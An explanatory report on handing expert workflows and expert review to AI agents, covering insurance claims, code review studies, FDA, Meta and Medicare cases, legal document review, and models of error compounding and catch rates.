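# Automating Expert Workflows and Expert Review with AI Agents

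## What expert review does and what it means to automate it

Expert review is the step in which a qualified person who did not do a piece of work examines it before anyone relies on it. For example, an engineer reads a colleague's code before it enters the product, referees read a manuscript for a journal, and assessors at a drug regulator go through a company's trial data. Review is one part of an expert workflow, the full series of steps by which a professional turns a request into finished, approved work.

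Companies have begun to hand long stretches of that chain, sometimes including the review, to AI agents. These are language models that plan and carry out several steps with tools, such as search or code, without a person directing each one. Whether it is sensible to hand over the review depends on what the review was doing, which is not entirely obvious. The best records of what review does come from software engineering, where the tools log every comment and approval.

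### One claim from request to payment

Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, a system the insurer launched in Australia in July 2025 for food-spoilage claims under AUD 500. In its example, a storm cuts the power to a house in Adelaide for 20 hours, AUD 250 worth of food spoils, and the owner files a claim online. Seven agents process the claim as an agent pipeline (several agents or model calls in a fixed order, often with one checking another's output). A planner agent starts the process, and a cyber agent monitors data security. A coverage agent checks that the policy covers spoiled food, a weather agent looks for a storm that matches the claim, a fraud agent looks for signs of fraud, and a payout agent calculates the amount. An audit agent then reviews the whole process and writes a summary for a claims handler, who decides whether to pay.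 The claim reaches this last step less than five minutes after the owner files it.

If Allianz had introduced only the weather agent, it would have automated a task. The handler would still open the claim, ask the agent about the storm, read the answer and carry on, so someone who already knew the file would see any wrong answer. When the whole workflow is automated, each agent's output goes straight to the next agent, and nobody has looked at the steps behind a proposed decision by the time it reaches a person. The handler used to do a good deal of informal checking in the course of the work, and the final review now has to make up for the loss of that checking.

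Automating the review is a further step. In Nemo, the audit agent does the review, but a person still makes the decision. If the handler reads only the summary, no human examines the file itself. Allianz doesn't specify in its description whether the handler reads the summary or the file, which probably matters more than whether a person is involved at all.

An Allianz executive says that Nemo, by design, never automates payout decisions. Allianz handles pet insurance differently. According to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims were processed fully automatically in 2025, and the system routes cases to human experts when it is uncertain. Both accounts come from Allianz, and they disagree about how long a food claim took before Nemo (four days or more in one, around seven in the other), so the size of the speed-up is somewhat uncertain.

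### What a review can do

Finding errors is the purpose of review that people most often name first. Bacchelli and Bird's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44% ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. The paper also sorted 570 review comments by subject. Only 14% concerned defects, while 29% proposed improvements that did not affect correctness, such as clearer wording or the removal of unused code. Of the 78 comments on defects, 65 dealt with logical slips like a wrong condition. Five dealt with security, about 1% of the total, which is consistent with the share reported in *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the literature.

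Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues found a similar pattern at Google in *Modern Code Review* (2018). They asked 44 engineers about a change that a colleague had just reviewed. Two said the comments had found a bug, but all 44 agreed that code review at Google was valuable. Either they were wrong about its value or they valued it for something besides finding bugs.

They may have had both reasons. In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), 85% of the research software engineers surveyed agreed that review reduces bugs, but about 92% said it makes code easier to maintain. These are opinions, and people tend to think well of a practice they spend hours on. Still, we can describe the benefits beyond reducing bugs fairly precisely.

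Expert reviewers judge which errors matter. A reviewer who lists forty trivial errors and one fatal one without distinguishing them leaves the author to work out which is serious. A senior developer told Bacchelli and Bird about reviews in which someone commented on formatting and missed a security problem. This judgement seems to depend on knowing the surrounding code. In their study, 82% of the programmers said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, mainly in that it was deeper.

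Someone must also decide whether the work passes. A list of findings doesn't settle this, since most real work has flaws and is released anyway. According to the Google engineering text that Abseil hosts, the primary goal of a code review is to get another engineer to consent to the change. How much this approval matters depends on the change's author. *Modern code review*, Reid's reading notes on the Google study, lists gatekeeping as the expectation when the author comes from another team, and education and maintaining norms when the author is new.

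Review also affects work before the reviewer opens it, because authors take more care when they expect a reader. *Code review and cooperative pair programming best practice* (2017) describes a team that made review mandatory and saw better code after four months, partly because the rule reminded programmers that others would see their work. That is one team's impression, with no comparison group, but it matches Google's original reason for adopting review. The early employee who introduced it there told Sadowski and colleagues that the goal was to force developers to write code that others could understand.

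Reviewing a colleague's work also teaches the reviewer how it functions, which helps when the colleague leaves. All but one of the Microsoft developers whom Bacchelli and Bird interviewed brought up learning without being asked, although only 12 of the 570 comments in their study were specifically about it. Most of this learning happens silently, so a count of comments will understate it. Juniors also learn from having their own work reviewed. Google developers in their first year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues, and Sadowski and colleagues interpret the later decline as a sign that the teaching works.

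Finally, review makes a named person responsible for the decision, so a customer, court or regulator can ask that person why the file was approved. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can serve every stated goal of code review at lower cost, but would still require human approval for high-risk changes, novel designs, and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable. To share knowledge, he proposes that agents write explanations on demand, which he expects to be richer than a busy colleague's remarks. He concedes that teams could lose some of the informal conversations through which they pass on unwritten knowledge.

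### Five degrees of change

"Automated review" can mean very different arrangements. It helps to separate them by what the person still reads.

1. AI advises the reviewer. A person examines the whole file and uses a model to explain or summarise parts of it.
2. AI is a second reviewer. The model and a person both examine the file, and the person weighs both sets of findings before deciding.
3. AI chooses what people read. This is triage: the system sends some cases to an expert and lets the rest pass without one.
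4. A person signs what AI reviewed. The model examines the file, and the person approves on the strength of its report.
5. No person is involved. The system examines the case and settles it.

Software teams already work at several of these degrees. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of developers at a large software company. Of those who answered questions about their use of AI in review, 79% used it to help them understand a change, which is advice. Meta has moved to triage for part of its code. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) describes a system there that automates review for selected changes of low to medium risk and sends riskier ones to people. Nemo is a case of signing if the handler reads only the summary. The German pet claims that go through without a handler involve no person,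 while the product line as a whole runs on triage. One company, or even one queue, can therefore operate at two degrees at once, and a statement like "we keep a human in the loop" does not specify which one applies.

The list runs from more human reading to less, but less reading does not necessarily mean more danger. Someone who signs a thousand summaries a day is named on every decision but may find almost no problems. Under triage, no person reads most of the files, but the rest may be read thoroughly. Triage may even keep authors careful as they write, as long as they cannot guess which files a person will open.

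When reviewers read less, some goals of review suffer more than others. *An Industrial Case Study on Shrinking Code Review Changesets through Remark Prediction* (2018) considers how each goal is affected when a tool leaves out the parts of a change that are unlikely to draw comment. The code's author learns as much as before, provided the same remarks come back. Colleagues stay informed if the team still circulates the reviews. The reviewer's learning is more at risk, because the remaining fragments have to make sense without the rest. The tool is also not allowed to skip any part that quality rules require someone to review. These conclusions come from reasoning rather than measurement, but they apply well beyond code.

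### Catch rate, false flags and compressed review

In an invented example, an insurer has 1,000 finished claim files, 50 of which contain one real error each. A reviewer spends 12 minutes on each file, 200 hours in all, and reports 70 problems, of which 40 are real. The catch rate, which is the share of real errors that the reviewer finds, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The other 30 reports are false flags, meaning reported problems that are not real. Each false flag takes up somebody's time, and if there are too many, colleagues learn to ignore the reports that matter.

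Now suppose the insurer cuts the reviewer's time to 50 hours, or three minutes a file, and the reviewer reports 30 problems, of which 20 are real. The catch rate has halved to 40%, and 30 errors go out where 10 did before. This is compressed review, in which expert review continues in name but with less time, fewer reviewers or fewer cases than before. The decline is hard to see in the records, because all 1,000 files still carry an approval. The reports even look better, since two in three are now correct, up from four in seven before the cut.

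In the same 50 hours, the reviewer could check 250 files at the old pace. If the insurer picks them at random, they will include 12 or 13 of the 50 faulty files on average, and the reviewer will find about 10, for an overall catch rate of 20%. If a model picks them and includes 40 of the faulty files, the reviewer will find 32, for an overall rate of 64%. The same saving in hours can therefore reduce the catch rate by three quarters if the files are picked at random, but by only a fifth if a model picks them this well.

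In practice, nobody knows that there were 50 errors. An organisation can easily count its approvals and flags, but it can only estimate a catch rate by rechecking the files that passed. The 14% that Bacchelli and Bird found describes what reviewers wrote about. It is not a catch rate, because the number of defects they missed is unknown. A catch rate also ignores severity, counting a misspelt street name and a payment to the wrong person as one error each. Finding an error also doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that a useful comment may lead to an incomplete fix, or to one that someone later reverses.

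### Cheap drafts and fixed reading time

Human review was no gold standard before agents arrived. It was slow, mostly because files sat waiting. Sadowski and colleagues measured a median of under four hours for the whole process at Google, but cite medians of roughly 15 to 24 hours for projects at other companies. Allianz's food claims took days because, after a storm, the claims teams were busy with more complex ones. It was costly as well. Google's developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing, about 8% of a 40-hour week. (Monperrus puts the figure for large organisations at 10 to 15% and cites the same Google study, which does not support a number that high.)

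Expert review was also inconsistent. The depth of a code review varied with how well the reviewer knew the files, and referees of scientific papers often disagree about the same manuscript. Most changes at Google had one reviewer, who approved them without further comment. Some of those changes were surely fine, but others may have been read in a hurry, and the approval alone doesn't show which.

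Agents make the work around the review cheaper. Suppose that preparing each of the 1,000 claim files used to take a handler an hour. Preparation then took 1,000 hours and review 200, a sixth of the total. Once agents prepare the files at almost no cost, those 200 hours account for nearly all of the labour cost, although the reviewer works no more slowly than before. Anyone looking for savings will therefore look at review. If cheaper preparation also raises the number of files to 3,000, the reviewer needs 600 hours, or has only four minutes per file in the original 200.

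*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the gap between the cost of automating work and the cost of verifying it. The cost of automation falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verification stays tied to human time and experience. Agents can then do a growing amount of work that people cannot afford to check, and a firm may profit from releasing that work unchecked because some of the harm falls on others. The model also suggests that chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first because a person can check them in seconds. The model is theoretical, and the paper does not measure how fast the gap is growing in any profession.

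In software, where the volume of code has grown faster than the time to read it, there are signs that review can shrink without anybody deciding that it should. Newman and colleagues asked developers to compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding. Of those developers, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. When asked how often they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often. These are self-reports from a single company.

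Monperrus would say that this shows why people should not be the ones approving the work. He argues that reviewers with more code than they can read will approve whatever looks right, so their approval gives no real assurance. If agents do the checking too, its cost falls along with the cost of drafting, and the gap closes. Catalini and colleagues call this a tempting shortcut that creates false confidence, because the machine that checks may share the blind spots of the machine that wrote. Monperrus acknowledges that risk for code. His general remedy for missed defects is to run several agents and require them to agree, which helps only to the extent that the agents are independent. The disagreement depends on what share of errors the checking agents catch, and neither side supplies that figure. Monperrus presents no new measurements, and the economists' warning comes from an economic model.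 Catch rates may also differ between kinds of file, as do the consequences of a missed error. An insurer can correct a wrong decision about AUD 250 of spoiled food with a second payment, but a drug regulator has no comparable remedy for patients who have already taken the drug.

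## Which expert reviews have been handed to AI or shortened

Few organisations that have handed reviews to AI have published what share of errors the checking agents catch, though they could measure it. The information they have published, or that reporters and litigants have obtained from them, is mostly about who now reads what, and some of it describes plans rather than current practice.

### Drug and device review at the FDA

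A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States sends its evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose scientists check whether the data support the company's claims. FDA officials said at a 2026 conference that staff had spent about half their time gathering information from guidance, regulatory history and submissions, according to *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, a summary of the talks by the law firm Skadden.

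Since mid-2025 staff have been able to give part of that work to Elsa, an assistant built on a large language model, which they use to read, write and summarise reports. In December 2025 the FDA added agents for longer tasks and listed pre-market reviews and "review validation" among their possible uses, but the announcement didn't record how staff had actually used them. Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews* reports that a spokesperson called the agents "exploratory" and said that they make no regulatory decisions and that staff validate every output before using it in an official action. By that description, product review is still at the first of the five degrees, where AI advises a person who examines the whole file. Having an agent check a staff member's finished review would move it to the second.

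Elsa 4.0, which the FDA (2026) launched in May, lets staff build their own agents. The agency has also begun connecting it to a platform that combines more than 40 older data sources. The FDA says that human experts verify all the inputs, the analysis and the use of the outputs. This is hard to take literally, because a reviewer who checks a summary against every page behind it still has to read all those pages, even if better search and faster drafting save some time.

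Some AI errors are harder for a reviewer to catch than others. Several FDA employees told CNN in 2025 that Elsa, the agency's AI tool, invented studies and misrepresented research, and the agency's AI chief conceded that it can hallucinate, according to The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials*. A reviewer can catch an invented study by looking it up, but has to know what was in the file to notice that a summary left out a side effect.

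None of these accounts gives an error rate for product review. The only figure officials have offered, 98% accuracy, is for blacking out confidential business information in documents that the agency releases to the public. But a tool can be 98% accurate at that task without catching any confidential information. If 200 of 10,000 passages were confidential, a tool that blacked out nothing would be right about the other 9,800. The FDA's tool surely does better than that, but the accuracy figure doesn't show how much better.

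The change has gone further in inspections. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said that AI was helping to identify low-risk facilities for a trial of one-day inspections, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. AI is helping with triage, but inspectors still visit the facilities it helps to pick.

The FDA needs enough staff to keep the promise that they will validate everything. More than 80% of FDA staff now use generative AI, up from about 1% in early 2025, but the agency went through large layoffs over the same period. In November 2026 it had over 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Makary, the AI chief and the acting chief information officer had all left by July, and Bilodeau (2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*) found that it was unclear who now governs the programme. On December 1, Gardner (2026) reported another change of leadership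 in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*. The tools remain in use, according to a page the FDA (2026) published in November.

### Product risk assessments at Meta

Meta's product teams used to need reviewers' agreement before releasing an update. The reviewers assessed whether a new feature might violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread false information. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes a different process, based on internal Meta documents. The product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms for itself that it has met these requirements. People review a project if it raises new risks or if the team asks them to. According to the documents, Meta expected to automate up to 90% of all risk assessments.

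Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that it audits its systems' decisions. But the same documents show the company considering automation in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Both could be true if most decisions in a sensitive area are routine. A Meta privacy executive gave roughly that explanation to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He said that automation suits questions that need no "nuanced discussion", such as those covered by data-deletion rules that people have written in advance, and that a person handles issues the system flags or does not cover.

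Meta laid off members of its risk team in October 2025. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), citing the New York Times, put the number above 100. Meta gave no figure, according to *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025). Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for products, told staff that automation had made the results more accurate and reliable.

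The new process was in operation by March 2026. Protti (2026) wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that in most cases AI does a first pass and experts double-check it. This differs slightly from what the internal documents described. A project that gets an instant decision without reaching a reviewer is at the fifth degree, since only the team that wants to launch it is involved. If an expert checks each result, the process is at the fourth degree, or at the second if the expert opens the file.

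The two accounts could both be true. Meta conducts tens of thousands of these reviews a year. If experts spent ten minutes on each of 30,000, they would need 5,000 hours, or about three full-time jobs. Meta could therefore have cut the team heavily and still have someone look briefly at every case. "Double-checking" could also mean auditing a sample. Protti doesn't specify, and he gives no error rate to support his claim about accuracy.

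The reviews existed partly because of outside pressure. Current and former employees told Allyn and Bond that privacy reviews became a requirement after Meta's 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Meta is now contesting the FTC's role in a $5 billion privacy settlement from 2020. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that Meta's lawyer argued in November 2026 that a federal court has sole jurisdiction over that settlement.

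### Prior authorization in Medicare

Unlike the others, Medicare's WISeR trial (short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) mostly added a review. Traditional Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, let doctors perform most procedures without asking first, and contractors checked claims before and after payment. Since January 2026, more than a dozen procedures in six states have required advance approval, known as prior authorization, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports that providers can instead treat first and have the claim reviewed before payment.

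The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, hired six technology companies to do the reviews. Their software compares each request with Medicare's coverage rules, and a clinician must review every denial. Because this requirement applies to denials, requests that pass the software's check could presumably be approved without a clinician. WISeR would then be triage for approvals. Whether it is also triage for denials depends, as at Allianz, on whether the clinician reads the patient's file or the software's assessment of it.

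Figures from Texas give a rough idea of how often people and software disagree. About 62 of every 100 requests were approved at first, and the total rose to 84 after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Washington Post numbers cited in the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Physicians therefore approved 22 of the 38 requests they reviewed, or 58%. This can't be treated as an error rate, because the software may have been meant to pass doubtful requests to physicians, and some requests may have lacked paperwork. The figures also don't show how many of the 16 final denials or the 62 initial approvals were correct.

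CMS pays the companies a share of the savings from requests that do not end in a paid claim, so they have a financial interest in denying requests. It takes back the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and it lowers the pay of companies with poor quality scores, but only by 5 to 10%, according to a CMS guide obtained by the EFF (Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group). A company that lost 10% of its rate could recover the loss by increasing the value of its denials by about 11%, provided patients did not successfully appeal the extra ones.

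The EFF got that guide by suing CMS. Cohen (2026) published about 1,000 pages of records in September in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, and Cohen and Guariglia (2026) added over 800 more in October in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. The EFF opposes much of the programme, but the CMS letters are damaging even without its commentary. CMS challenged four of the six companies within three months. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when it should have issued initial decisions within three days. Washington's had sent out blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its pattern of denials. The contractors that replied mostly blamed a rushed start. The records also show that two companies denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months, but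 a denial rate can't be calculated without the total number of requests.

We know more about how much care patients received. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a research letter by Neprash and Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Use of epidural steroid injections, a common treatment for back pain, fell by 15.0% relative to the baseline, and use of the other services by 19.5%. Neprash said that they can't yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary, which we could learn from a catch rate. The comparison also includes the effect of requiring permission at all, so an entirely human process might have reduced use just as much.

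Hospitals in Washington State have complained of denials that do not match clinical criteria, according to a report from Senator Cantwell's office. In a survey of 16 of these hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete.

WISeR was still running in late November 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in May that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress first. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. Hanson notes that the next spending bill, due by December 11, could still cut off the program's funding.

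### Regulations, documents and accounts

The record is thinner in the remaining fields, and most of it is older.

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model. An agency's lawyers and subject specialists normally take months or years to write a rule. At a demonstration for staff, a presenter said that the model could do 80 to 90% of the writing. The department had reportedly already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule, and its general counsel told staff that the rules needed only to be "good enough". Under this plan, AI drafts the rules and the specialists review them. White House review and public comment still follow, but the checking that specialists did while writing is lost, as it is when AI agents prepare an insurance claim.

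Law firms have the longest experience with handing review to software, because of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Junior lawyers used to read every document. In 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a federal judge in New York approved a method in which lawyers label a sample, software ranks the rest by likely relevance, and lawyers read from the top. They can then audit a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate what they missed. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack found in 2011 that teams using such software caught about 77% of the relevant documents on average, against 59% for people reading everything.

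Those systems predate language models, and contract review is a different task. When the testing company Vals AI compared legal tools with lawyers in February 2025, the lawyers scored about 80% at marking up contracts and the best tool scored 65%. Neither result measures how agents perform in late 2026.

In financial audit, staff traditionally examine a sample of a company's transactions, and a partner signs the opinion. Software can now scan every entry and flag unusual ones for staff to follow up, but the partner still signs. The Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, reviewed the six largest firms in June 2025 and found that they did not formally monitor how automated tools affected audit quality. The review covered automated tools in general, not agents in particular, but a firm that doesn't monitor the effect of simpler tools probably has no error rate to publish for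 its agents either.

### Outside safety testers of AI models

In the last case, a company shortened expert review without handing it to AI. Before releasing a new model, AI developers let outside specialists test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to run tests that had once taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests.

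If that tester's recollection is right, a review lasting a few days would have missed those capabilities, however skilled the testers were. This counts as compressed review because the developer still releases the model with a statement that outsiders tested it. Test periods may well have changed since 2025.

### The seven cases side by side

The accounts cited here include an error rate for the review itself in only one of the seven cases, document review in law firms. The best-known figures for that case are 15 years old.

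| Case and degree | What experts did before | What AI does now | What people still do | Published error rate | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA product review: first degree | Gathered and assessed the evidence | Searches, summarises, drafts; agents optional | Assess and decide | None; 98% accuracy is for redaction | In use; over 1,000 open jobs, November 2026 |
| Meta risk assessments: fourth or fifth degree | Approved each launch | Gives most decisions or a first pass | Write rules, handle new risks, check or audit | None | In use, March 2026 |
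| US regulations: AI drafts | Wrote the rules | Writes a first draft | Edit and approve | None | Plan with early use, January 2026 |
| Medicare's WISeR: third degree for approvals | Checked claims; few advance approvals | Compares requests with coverage rules | Clinicians review denials | None; physicians approved 58% of initial refusals in Texas | Running, November 2026; funding in dispute |
| Law firm document review: third degree | Read every document | Ranks documents | Read the top ranks and a sample of the rest | 77% caught, against 59% for people (2011) | Established in discovery |
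| Financial audit: first to third degree | Checked samples of transactions | Picks out unusual entries | Follow up and sign | None | Effect on quality not formally monitored, June 2025 |
| Outside tests of AI models: compressed | Tested for months | Runs some automated tests | Test for days | None | Reported April 2025 |

### What predicts replacement

High volume explains much of the table. Meta conducts tens of thousands of assessments a year, and a single lawsuit can involve millions of documents. The FDA has gone further in automating document redaction and the choice of inspection sites than in automating drug approvals, which are far fewer. Written criteria explain mostly the same cases. WISeR's companies apply existing coverage rules, and Meta begins with questions whose rules people can write in advance. Meta also automates the review of some lower-risk code. The two explanations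 are hard to separate because organisations tend to write detailed criteria for decisions they make often.

Ease of appeal is a worse predictor of which reviews have been handed to AI or shortened. A patient can contest a WISeR denial, but may wait weeks in pain for the outcome. Private insurers already face lawsuits over denials made with the help of algorithms. Someone harmed by a new Meta feature has nothing to appeal, and will usually not know that a risk assessment took place.

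Writing major regulations and testing new AI models fit none of these explanations. An agency writes relatively few major regulations, has no checklist for a good one, and cannot quickly undo a bad one. Tests of new AI models are rarer still, and the testers are partly looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet. In both cases, the organisation that wanted to move faster also controlled how long the experts had. The same is true at Meta, where managers judge product teams partly on how quickly they launch. By contrast, an FDA reviewer doesn't work for the company waiting for an answer, and the FDA says its staff still make the decisions.

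The seven cases suggest asking who gains from a quick answer and who is harmed by a missed error, which is close to Catalini's argument about unchecked work. This is tentative, because cases that attracted attention are not a representative sample. Less publicized reviews inside banks or engineering firms might show something else.

The opposing party in a lawsuit wants the missing documents and can ask a judge to make the firm show how many its method missed, which may also explain why document review is the exception on error rates. Meta's users have no such opportunity, and neither do the patients who will take a drug that an FDA reviewer assessed with Elsa.

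## Testing agents on whole jobs rather than single tasks

Because there are few published error rates, anyone deciding whether to hand work to agents has to measure how often they get it wrong, and the test has to cover the whole job. Scores on separate tasks are easier to get, but they can make an agent look much more reliable than it is on the whole job.

### Twenty steps at 98%

Suppose an agent prepares a claim file in twenty steps and gets each step right 98% of the time. If the steps fail independently and a single wrong step spoils the file, the chance of a correct file is 0.98^20, or about 67%. About one file in three would be wrong, even though the agent would fail only 2% of tests on individual steps. To get 95% of files right, it would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

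About 33 of every 100 files are wrong before review. If a final reviewer catches 80% of the wrong files and never flags a correct one, the reviewer sends back about 27 and passes about 7, which make up 9% of the files that pass. If the agent redoes the returned files no more reliably than before, and the reviewer checks them again, 9% of the files finally delivered are wrong.

The company could instead have someone check every step and correct errors on the spot, also catching 80% of them. About 8% of files would then be wrong, which is hardly better, and each file would need twenty checks, compared with between one and two for the final review. Checking every step saves the agent from redoing whole files, but that matters little when the agent's work is nearly free. This is roughly why companies drop the intermediate checks.

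Treating errors as independent is a simplification. Real errors often cluster in difficult cases. If one file in ten is hard and the agent fails 11% of the steps in those files but 1% in the others, it still averages 98% per step, yet about 75% of files come out right instead of the 67% expected under independence. The agent may also correct an earlier mistake at a later step.

Other departures make the result worse. An agent that misreads the date of a claim may go on to find the wrong storm and calculate the wrong payout. The file is then consistent, so a reviewer who looks for contradictions finds none. The 80% catch rate can also fall. Suppose the agent starts checking its own work and halves the number of wrong files, mostly by removing the obvious errors. If the reviewer catches only 60% of the subtler ones, about 7 wrong files in 100 get through, the same as before.

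### When it pays to automate a run of steps

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a firm that must complete a sequence of steps with the least human time. A person can do a step by hand, or let AI do it and check the output. If AI does several steps in a row, which the paper calls a chain, the person checks only the last output. The person retries until an attempt succeeds, so the expected human time is the time for one check divided by the probability that every step in the chain succeeds.

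The paper works through an example with three steps, with all times in the same arbitrary unit:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success | Cheapest way to do it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | By hand, 25 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | By hand, 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | With AI, 4.4 |

Choosing the cheapest method for each step separately costs 35.4 units in total. If AI does all three steps, an attempt succeeds only about 26% of the time (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), so the person needs nearly four attempts on average. But each attempt costs only the 4 units it takes to check step 3, for a total of 15.6 units. The firm therefore gives step 2 to AI, although a person does it better and more cheaply, because having a person do it would break up the chain of AI steps.

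An expert review between two steps that AI can do is in the same position as step 2. A firm can save money by removing it even if AI is poor at reviewing, because most of the saving comes from the neighbouring steps. Under the model, this change may also be sudden, since small improvements in AI have little effect until a longer chain becomes the cheapest option, and then the firm reorganises several steps at once.

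The calculation assumes that the person at the end recognises every failure, which no reviewer in this report has managed. If that person catches only 80% of failed attempts, fewer attempts go back and the expected cost of the chain falls from 15.6 to 9.9, which a firm that counts only hours would see as a saving. But 37% of the accepted results would be wrong, compared with about 2% if AI did only step 3, with the same reviewer and no errors in the steps done by hand.

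Demirer and colleagues also assume that checking a report takes the same effort whether AI only wrote it or ran the analysis too. They note that chaining would keep its advantage even if checks took longer, as long as the extra checking takes less effort than doing the extra step separately. That answers the objection about effort, but a person who reads only the report may be unable to tell that AI fetched the wrong data three steps earlier.

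Some evidence suggests that firms already behave as the model predicts. The economists combined descriptions of occupations and business processes with records of what people use AI for. AI-executed steps occurred consecutively more often than they would by chance, and among similar steps, those next to AI-executed steps were more likely to go to AI. AI did a smaller share of the work when the steps that suit it were scattered through a workflow. A language model ordered the steps in one of the two datasets, but the pattern also appeared in the other, where practitioners supplied the order. The data don't show whether the AI's results were right.

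### Why the remaining human steps can gain in value

These models build on economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes David Autor's summary: if one step fails, the whole process fails, so automation that makes some steps more reliable raises the value of the remaining human steps.

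Suppose a file needs nineteen machine steps and one human decision, all of which must be right. If each machine step is 98% reliable, all nineteen succeed 68% of the time, and making the human decision ten percentage points more accurate adds 6.8 correct files per 100. If each machine step is 99.9% reliable, the same improvement adds 9.8.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026) point out in *O-Ring Automation* that a worker has limited time, so when machines take over some tasks, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and can give more thought to difficult diagnoses. The worker's income can rise as a result, but this isn't guaranteed. Lawyers, for example, might simply have less to do, so their firm would need fewer of them. The effect on wages also becomes harder to predict once full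 automation is a realistic alternative.

More reliable agents may strengthen the case for having a person decide whether to pay a claim, but they weaken the case for having a person look for errors. Every file needs that decision, whereas the value of finding errors depends on how many there are. With twenty steps at 98%, the reviewer in the earlier example stops about 27 wrong files in every 100, but at 99.9% there are only two wrong files to find. The reviewer also has to get the extra time. An insurer that uses it to process three times as many files gets none of the improvement that Gans and Goldfarb describe.

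### Tests built from real jobs

Several groups have tried to assess how reliably agents complete whole jobs by giving them what a client or manager would give a professional and then judging the work they return.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy, with tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. Its main measure is how often the AI's work beats an expert's. When GDPval launched in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or drew on 47% of 220 tasks and GPT-5 on 38.8%, according to CoinGeek. Those models are now several generations old. A reviewer also needs to know how serious the AI's failures are, which even an up-to-date score wouldn't show because it counts a narrow loss the same as a dangerous mistake.

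The Remote Labor Index has more recent scores and a stricter test. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare each AI result with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work was at least as good.

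The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. By November 10, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. An undated Scale Labs leaderboard gives the same scores for those two but doesn't list Fable 5.2, so the top figure is less certain. Either way, a company that tested an agent in the spring can't rely on the result in the autumn, and which model it uses may matter as much as whether it uses one.

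According to Welingelichte Kringen, agents still have most trouble when many files have to agree with one another, as in a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side. That fits the idea that the risk of failure compounds across linked steps, but another result doesn't. The Center for AI Safety found in its July report, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, that agents' success did not fall as projects took people longer. If every hour of work added the same independent risk of failure, long projects should have failed much more often. Current models finished some jobs that take professionals hours but could not do some quick ones, such as transcribing music. The time a job takes a person is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can do it.

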